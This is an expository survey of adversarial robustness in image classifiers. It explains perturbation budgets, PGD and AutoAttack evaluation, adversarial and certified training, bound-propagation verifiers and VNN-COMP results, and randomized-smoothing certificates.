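# Adversarial robustness across a range of perturbation budgets in one model

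## Perturbation budgets, attacks and certificates

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an altered picture that looks the same, or nearly so, to a person but that the classifier labels wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such pictures by searching for the change that most increased a network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

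Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph by moving the input values by only 0.007, the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They attribute this mainly to the way small changes add up in the weighted sums that a network computes. If a sum has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by εmn. Even a tiny picture has thousands of inputs, so the increase can be large when ε is small.

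### Norms and budgets

A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it states how large a change it covers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a list of 3,072 changes, δ, and a norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

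The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input under a robustness claim, measured in a stated norm. A customary budget on CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. It lets the attacker change every number at once, each by at most 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across all the numbers. With ε = 0.5, also customary on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change one number by half its full range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 by about 2.3 levels each.

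The two kinds of budget convert only loosely. For a list of d numbers, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the inequalities

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A value of ε defines a perturbation budget only when its norm is specified. With d = 3,072, for example, a change within 8/255 in ℓ∞ can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget.

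A budget is the defender's assumption, and real attackers may exceed it. Here, attack strength means the size of the change that the attacker actually uses, whereas *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the phrase for the number of iterations or queries an attack makes. The usual assumption about the attacker's knowledge is more generous to the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend that a defender assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. They concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use because a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. A model that withstands those small changes may still fail against realistic attacks.

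### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Write B(x, ε) for the ball of radius ε around an image x, meaning the set of all valid images within distance ε of it. The robust accuracy of a classifier f on N test images with correct labels y is

$$\mathrm{RA}_f(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,f(x')=y_i \ \text{ for every } x'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A single wrongly labelled point anywhere in the ball costs the image its place. At ε = 0 the ball shrinks to the image itself, and the formula gives clean accuracy, the ordinary share of correct answers.

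Random sampling is unlikely to find that single point, so an attacker searches for it instead. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure.

### PGD and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search. It starts from the original image plus a random change within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, with respect to each input value; the sign of the gradient gives the direction in which moving that value raises the loss. Every value takes a small step of size α in its direction. If a step has carried a value further than ε from where it began, the algorithm pulls it back to the limit, which is the projection. Then the cycle repeats:

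$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection. Goodfellow and colleagues had taken a single step of size ε, the "fast gradient sign method", and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the repeated version with small steps. How much the repetition matters is plain from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who attacked one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. The single step left 56.1%, seven steps of PGD left 50.0% and twenty steps left 45.8%. The network was the same throughout; only the search had improved.

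PGD can also fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD can't find adversarial examples even if they lie close by. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no tuning. The first is a PGD that halves its step when progress stalls. The second uses the same scheme with a loss that does not change when the network's output scores are rescaled, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four breaks it. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy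 than originally reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 89.48% under the first attack alone to 0.00% under all four.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses AutoAttack as its primary measure, with 20-step and 100-step PGD as checks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports results under 20-step PGD unless otherwise stated. AutoAttack and PGD figures are not interchangeable.

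### Adversarial training

The most durable way of making a network robust uses the attack during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over perturbations δ:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacker's output. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered images. For CIFAR-10, PGD took seven steps of 2/255 each, within a total budget of 8/255.

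If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss were small enough on an image, no allowed change to that image could fool the network. PGD only approximates that maximum, so adversarial training produces a network that resists the attacks its trainers could run. The trainer also fixes ε as a constant before training, and the resulting weights suit that one value.

### Upper and lower bounds

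Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of 100 images. Anyone can verify these by feeding the altered images to the network and checking that it mislabels them. The attack's failure on the other 60 doesn't prove that the network is robust on those images. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that bound but can't raise it.

A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that the network's prediction on a given image stays the same throughout the ball. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof and a correct prediction. If the proof succeeds for 45 of the 100 images, robust accuracy is at least 45%. Some of the remaining 55 may be perfectly robust without the proof method being strong enough to establish it. So, at any one budget,

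$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

It would be better to know the exact robust accuracy, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. No known method can compute it in reasonable time for networks of useful size.

The proved lower bound on robust accuracy is occasionally close to the upper bound found by attacks. For one network on MNIST, a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proved lower bound of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞. The network's developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. The remaining gap of 0.64 percentage points corresponds to 64 digits that have been neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

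Such agreement is unusual. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of RobustBench, their public ranking of robust models, because lower bounds are often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification. That seems a fair choice for a ranking. A certifier, the person or body that has to vouch for a model, has more reason to use lower bounds, because a valid one will still hold after a better attack, which may reduce the upper bound.

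### The nesting property

Take one fixed classifier f and two budgets in the same norm, ε₁ < ε₂. Every image within ε₁ of x is also within ε₂ of x, so B(x, ε₁) lies inside B(x, ε₂). If f is correct everywhere in the larger ball, it is correct everywhere in the smaller one. Every image that counts towards robust accuracy at ε₂ therefore counts at ε₁ too, and

$$\mathrm{RA}_f(\varepsilon_2)\le \mathrm{RA}_f(\varepsilon_1).$$

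Robust accuracy never rises as the perturbation budget ε grows. A proof of robustness at 8/255 also holds at every smaller budget, such as 4/255 or 1/255, with no further computation. An adversarial example of size 3/255 counts against the classifier at every budget of 3/255 or more. If measured accuracy rises with ε, the rise reflects a weak attack rather than a strength of the model, because the attack at the larger budget missed examples that the attack at the smaller budget found.

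A proof at ε₂ does not cover larger perturbations. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 stays accurate under attack up to that budget, but its accuracy drops sharply soon after it. Nesting also extends across norms, but its use there is limited. By the inequalities above, the ℓ2 ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so an ℓ∞ proof at 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes up to 8/255, or 0.031, which is one sixteenth of the customary ℓ2 budget.

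The argument assumes that f is fixed. A network whose behaviour depends on an extra input is a family of classifiers, one for each value of that input. Nesting holds for each classifier separately, and the argument does not extend a proof about one classifier to another, even at a nearby value of the input.

### The robustness curve

Göpfert and colleagues proposed looking at all budgets together with a robustness curve, which plots robust error (the complement of robust accuracy) against ε. Many later papers plot robust accuracy instead, which turns the curve upside down. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve through distances. An image's distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err, or zero if the classifier already errs, and robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. For example, five images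 with distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255, give 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. An attack can overestimate these distances but never underestimate them, so the measured accuracy curve lies on or above the true one.

Most evaluations report robustness at only one perturbation budget. The robustness curves of two models can cross, so their ranking can change with the budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences gave results for a single budget only. Scionis and colleagues made the same complaint about benchmarks six years later.

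Researchers have given few reasons for choosing that point. Goodfellow and colleagues justified using 0.25 on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits after such a change. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 there and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and these values became customary. Croce and colleagues took the RobustBench budgets from the existing literature, assuming that changes of this size preserve the true label. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) also took its budgets from earlier work, RobustBench in particular. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for the customary values. Preserving the true label is a sensible requirement, but many values of ε satisfy it.

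Their own measurements at least give an upper limit on the budget. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes that they found is 0.27 apart in ℓ∞. The midpoint is 0.135 from each image, and no classifier can give it both labels, so at budgets of about 34/255 and above, at least one of the two images cannot count as robust. The customary 8/255 is roughly a quarter of that limit. For a set of German traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, which puts the limit near 9/255, only slightly above the customary budget.

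Because the budget is so loosely fixed and real attack strength is unknown in advance, a defender has reason to want robustness over a range of budgets. The obvious approach is to train a separate model, or specialist, for each budget, since a specialist tends to do badly at other budgets. But each added budget requires more training, and a finite set of specialists can't include every budget in a continuous range. Hou and Liu address this problem with a conditioned model, a single network that takes an extra number as input and changes its behaviour with it. The value given to that input when the model is used is called the setting.

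1. How can anyone certify a network's robustness at a stated budget?
2. Can one conditioned model replace a set of specialists?
3. What would a certifier have to test before vouching for such a model over a whole range of budgets?

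## Bound propagation: certifying one network at one stated budget

One way to certify a network is to work out, for every neuron, a range that its value cannot leave while the input stays within the budget. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a network's prediction constant over a set of inputs, starts from one image and one value of ε and carries these ranges forward, layer by layer, to the output. The answer is yes or no. Either the ranges at the output rule out every wrong label, or they don't and the image goes without a certificate. (Other kinds of certificate return a radius instead.)

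### From the input to the margin

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. The margin of the correct class y over another class j is the score of y minus the score of j. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image has nine margins. The prediction stays correct throughout the ball exactly when all nine stay positive there, so the verifier needs a lower bound on each.

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the cheapest way to get one. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, describe it as pushing a box through the network. In an ℓ∞ ball, every input value lies in an interval with the original value at its centre and radius ε. A linear layer computes weighted sums, with weights W and constants b, and turns a box with centre c and radius r into a box with

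$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, the function that replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one alone, so the verifier applies it to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, each margin is a weighted sum of neurons. The verifier takes the lower end of a neuron's interval where its weight is positive and the upper end where its weight is negative, and the total is a lower bound on the margin. If all nine bounds are positive, the image is robust at ε. If one is negative, nothing follows, because the box may contain values that no real input can produce.

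### A network with one input

The size of that slack is easy to see in a network with a single input x and two classes, whose margin is

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 0.5 .$$

At x = 2 the margin is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network picks the correct class. For any x above 1 the two ReLU terms differ by 1 and the margin stays at 0.5. Between 0 and 1 the margin equals x − 0.5, which reaches zero at x = 0.5. The prediction at x = 2 therefore stays correct under every change smaller than 1.5, so the true radius is 1.5.

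Interval bounds do much worse. When x lies between 2 − ε and 2 + ε, the term ReLU(x) is at least 2 − ε and the term ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1 + ε. The lower bound on the margin is

$$(2-\varepsilon) - (1+\varepsilon) - 0.5 \;=\; 0.5 - 2\varepsilon ,$$

which is positive only for ε below 0.25, a sixth of the true radius. The calculation combines the smallest possible x in one term with the largest possible x in the other, although both terms contain the same x.

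### Linear bounds and branch and bound

A linear bound avoids this by keeping each neuron as an expression in x for as long as possible. For ε up to 1, x − 1 cannot become negative, so both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged. The margin is then x − (x − 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the bound certifies every budget up to 1.

Beyond 1, the sign of x − 1 is uncertain, and the verifier can split the problem into two cases:

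- If x ≥ 1, the margin is 0.5, as before.
- If x < 1, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is at least (2 − ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − ε.

Both results are positive for every ε below 1.5, so the split closes the gap. It needs the linear bounds to do so, because interval arithmetic applied to the case x ≥ 1 gives 1 − (1 + ε) − 0.5, which is negative at any budget.

A large network has too many uncertain ReLUs to split them all, so verifiers first try to enclose each one between two straight lines. This is a linear relaxation. If a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

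$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

Substituting these lines backwards through the layers turns the bound on the margin into one linear function of the input, whose minimum over the ball is easy to compute. In the example, the upper line alone also gives 1.5 − ε without a split, because the line touches the ReLU at the end of the range where the margin is smallest.

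Choosing α well is not always enough. If the constant in the margin is +0.4 instead of −0.5, and the input is x = 1 with ε = 2, then x runs from −1 to 3 and the true minimum of the margin is 0.4. The upper line for ReLU(x − 1) is now (x + 1)/2, which equals 0.5 at x = 0, where ReLU(x) and any line αx below it are both zero. No choice of α can therefore lift the bound above 0 − 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the certificate fails. Splitting on the sign of x − 1 gives a bound of 1.4 for x ≥ 1 and 0.4 for x ≤ 1, so the certificate succeeds.

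Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier bounds the margin, splits on an uncertain ReLU if the bound is negative, and bounds both halves again, continuing until every case has a positive bound or it finds a real counterexample. With k uncertain ReLUs, there may be up to 2^k cases. The procedure is a complete verifier, meaning that it always reaches an answer given unlimited time. In practice there is a time limit, so a run can also end undecided.

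α,β-CROWN is the leading program of this kind. Its developers describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). CROWN is the method of propagating lines, α stands for adjusting the lines' slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, and β stands for building the conditions of each split into the propagation.

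### Which verifier, and for how long

Whether an image is certified at ε depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network, although a valid proof establishes a property of the network alone. For example, at ε = 0.5, linear bounds certify the one-input network above, but interval bounds do not.

Real networks show the same dependence on a much larger scale. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The network trained for 2/255 kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For the 8/255 network, the figures were 41.62% and 0.0%. The certified accuracies are so far below the AutoAttack accuracies that they are almost uninformative as lower bounds on robust accuracy.

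The difficulty comes largely from the number of uncertain ReLUs. Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to count them on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and found that 65.5% were uncertain over the ball in an adversarially trained network, against 1.18% in a network trained with IBP. Branch and bound therefore has far too many cases to work through in the adversarially trained network, but few in the IBP-trained one.

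### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Certified training produces networks of the second kind by including the bounds in the training loss. Adversarial training computes the loss at a point found by an attack. IBP training instead propagates the whole ball as a box, takes the lower bound on every margin, and computes the loss as if these bounds were the network's actual margins. The result is never below the true worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees that the true loss is also low.

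On these benchmarks, training with loose interval bounds usually produced better networks than training with tighter ones. Müller and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute this to the harder optimization problems that tighter bounds create. But in their measurements, most linear and convolutional layers multiplied the radius of an interval box by between 10 and 100. Training against such inflated boxes pushes the network to suppress much of its response to the input, which lowers its ordinary accuracy.

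SABR, the method that Müller and colleagues propose, propagates a smaller box. For each training image it

1. runs PGD to find a point within the budget where the loss is high,
2. draws a box of radius λε around that point, where λ is a fraction between 0 and 1,
3. moves the box, if necessary, so that it lies inside the original ball, and
4. computes the IBP loss on the small box only.

At λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training. The loss on a small box no longer bounds the worst case over the ball, but the certificate is still valid because a separate verifier checks the whole ball after training.

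A smaller λ makes the choice of verifier matter more. Müller and colleagues trained networks at a series of λ values and ran three verifiers of increasing precision on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At λ = 1, the three verifiers' results hardly differed. As λ shrank, the share of images certified by intervals fell quickly. The share certified by branch and bound rose at first, because the networks had become more accurate, but it also fell once λ was small enough.

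### Why the ranking depended on the budget

Before SABR, the methods that did best at 2/255 trailed at 8/255, and vice versa. COLT and IBP-R, which mainly use adversarial training but add bounds, certified 60.5% and 61.97% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 but under 28% at 8/255. IBP and CROWN-IBP, which train on bounds over the whole perturbation ball, certified 52.85% and 53.97% at 2/255 but 34.97% and 33.38% at 8/255.

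The growth of boxes may explain this. Müller and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how neuron inputs are distributed, that the average size of the box leaving a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the size of the box entering it. A fourfold larger budget therefore makes the final bounds more than four times as loose. At 8/255, the bounds of a lightly constrained network are too loose for the verifier to prove much, and only heavy constraints during training keep them tight enough. At 2/255, the same constraints are stronger than verification requires. The IBP network at 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 66.84%, against about 78% for COLT and IBP-R, and this limits its certified accuracy, which can't exceed clean accuracy.

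In 2022, SABR did well at both budgets, with 62.84% at 2/255 and 35.13% at 8/255. Later methods mix the adversarial and IBP losses directly. MTL-IBP, for instance, minimizes a weighted average of the two. De Palma's CC-Dist adds distillation. It trains the new network to produce internal values similar to those of an adversarially trained teacher, while a mixed loss keeps the new network verifiable.

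| Training method | Clean, 2/255 network | Certified at 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 network | Certified at 8/255 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% | Müller and colleagues |
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 27.87% | Müller and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 46.29% | 33.38% | Müller and colleagues |
| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% | Müller and colleagues |
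| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% | Müller and colleagues |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% | De Palma |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 models | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |

The last row holds the highest certified accuracies in the table at both budgets. Konstantin Kaulen trained these models for a benchmark in the 2026 competition and describes them as state of the art. The two figures come from two different networks, as their different clean accuracies show, and the benchmark's description confirms that each network has its own budget. The CC-Dist figures also come from separate networks, since each is an average over six training runs at its budget.

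Between 2022 and 2026, the best figure in the table rose by 3.2 percentage points at 2/255 but by less than half a point at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at the larger budget. Lipschitz networks, whose architecture restricts how fast the output can change, do better at 8/255. SortNet, one such network, had already reached 40.39% there in 2022, though only 56.94% at 2/255.

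Using the 8/255 network for both budgets would lower certified accuracy at 2/255 by at least 8.85 points. The network trained for 2/255 is certified on 66.04% of the images at that budget, while the 8/255 network can't exceed its clean accuracy of 57.19%, however good the verifier. The 8/255 network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is at least 35.49%, because the budgets are nested and its proofs at 8/255 also hold at 2/255. Little has been published about budgets between the two. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also tests CIFAR-10 only at 2/255 and 8/255, and describes the choice as following recent work.

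### What verifiers can prove, and in what time

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The limits averaged about 140 seconds, and most teams ran their tools on a cloud machine with one A10G graphics card. α,β-CROWN came first, proving the property in 1,982 problems and reporting counterexamples in 1,182, together 94% of the total.

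That percentage somewhat overstates what the best tools can do, because many of the networks are small or have only a few inputs. For example, the networks in ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 186 of its problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem.

Image classifiers are harder to verify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 17 or 19 convolutional layers, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 images robust, found counterexamples for 33, and left 40 undecided. The proposers had removed images that plain CROWN could verify, so the undecided share over all images would be lower. For vision transformers, the proposers had to cut the networks to two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, and they set ε at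 only 1/255.

The benchmark built from Kaulen's certified models is the closest to a certifier's task. Its 60 problems were chosen to range from easy ones to some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. With about six minutes per problem, the winner proved 27 and refuted 11. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then computes linear bounds without splitting, also refuted 11 but proved none.

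Checking a whole test set at one budget takes far longer. Before the competition, Kaulen had run α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with the 1,000-second limit. Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 reached the limit. These alone took about 830 hours, or five weeks if run one after another. Such work can also use substantial hardware. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports computing certified accuracy by complete verification on a cluster with four H100 graphics cards in each node.

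The timeouts can also make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, Kaulen's standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of images undecided, and a wider version has 60.28% with 14.33% undecided. If the verifier showed that none of the remaining images are robustly classified, robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network may well be more robust, but nobody can yet prove it. Someone choosing a network for certification would still have good reason to prefer the standard one, because more of its predictions are proven robust.

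### When a proof is wrong

All of this assumes the verifier is sound, meaning it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. An implementation of bound propagation may be unsound even though the underlying mathematics is sound.

Rounding is the best-known cause. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the network run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. Rounding can push a computed lower bound slightly above zero when the true bound is below zero. The same network can also return slightly different scores in different software, because the order of additions affects the rounding. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore doesn't strictly cover the deployed network. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool, which placed third in 2026, is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but only when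 it runs on a CPU.

The competition had to change its rules because of this issue. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's limits by a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated limits, and the organizers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still earns its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. The organizers concede that cases very close to the boundary still depend on numerical details. A certifier could reasonably reject any proof whose margin is barely positive.

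Ordinary programming errors also matter, and they are hard to catch. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, so the organizers count a proof as wrong only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof that no tool refutes earns full points. The vision transformer benchmark excludes nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so its proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

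Two other benchmarks address this directly. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and SoundnessBench includes problems with planted counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. Over the whole main track, the organizers counted 955 incorrect results for one tool, 94 for another, 58 for a third and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts also include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they aren't error rates for proofs. The developer of the tool with 955 incorrect results attributes them partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Vibecheck, the runner-up, has no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

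Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is a better safeguard that would require each verifier to output its proof in a form others can check. A certifier could then confirm the result with a separate, much simpler program, without trusting the verifier.

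## Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks: certificates that return a radius

For each image, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks return a certified radius, the largest change for which the method proves that the prediction stays the same. A verifier, by contrast, starts from a value of ε. Certified accuracy at any budget is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a radius of at least that budget. One pass over the test set gives this share for every budget, and the model needs no extra input.

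### A majority vote under noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier out of an old one. Take any classifier f, called the base classifier, and an image x. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and record the label that f gives to the noisy picture. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that would win the most votes if one repeated this without end:

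$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a radius for this vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about f, including its size or architecture.

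To see why it holds, suppose the attacker moves the image by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too, and the winning label may lose votes. It loses the most when the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the winning label on one side and a rival on the other. Only the noise along δ then matters, and this noise follows a bell curve of width σ. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attacker's change uses up ‖δ‖₂/σ of them. The winning label therefore keeps a probability of at least

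$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 61% of the votes, and at 0.64 the guarantee runs down to 50%. A base classifier with such a flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

The formula treats all the other votes as if they went to a single class. It therefore certifies nothing when p is one half or less, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. The full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability, and replaces Φ⁻¹(p) with half the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. With 40% for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, it still gives a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.5. Most published results use the simpler formula.

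### What the sampling costs

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a finite number of votes. Their procedure

1. runs 100 noisy copies of the image through f to guess the winning label,
2. runs n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and counts the votes for that label,
3. computes a lower confidence bound p, which exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α, usually 0.001, and
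4. returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) if p is above one half, and abstains otherwise.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63 rather than 0.64. If 900 of 1,000 copies agreed, the radius would be about 0.55.

The sampling also sets a ceiling on the radius. Suppose every vote agrees. A label with true probability q would win all n votes with a chance of qⁿ, so the bound can't rise above the value at which this chance equals α:

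$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With n = 100,000 noisy copies of each image and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the largest provable radius is about 3.8σ. That is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 3.8 for σ = 1. This maximum grows very slowly with n, and raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million copies of each image.

The failure probability α applies to each image separately, so the expected number of wrong radii among 10,000 certified images is up to ten. Dividing α by 10,000 gives 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 radii at once. This lowers the ceiling on the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, so the probabilistic guarantee is a fairly small drawback.

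Computing time is a larger drawback. Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, or about 42 hours for the full test set. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection with 1,000 classes, it took 110 seconds per image, and they certified only 500.

Prediction also requires a vote, though over fewer noisy copies of the input than certification. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstention more likely without leaving the certified radius, because near its edge the winning label may get barely more than half the votes. The certificate rules out a different winner in a vote over infinitely many copies, but it doesn't guarantee that a small sample will produce an answer.

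### The choice of σ

A larger σ raises the ceiling of 3.8σ on the certified radius, but the added noise also obscures more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, while the largest radius it can certify is 1.9. A network trained without noise labels such images badly, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on images with the same noise, which requires a separate network for each σ.

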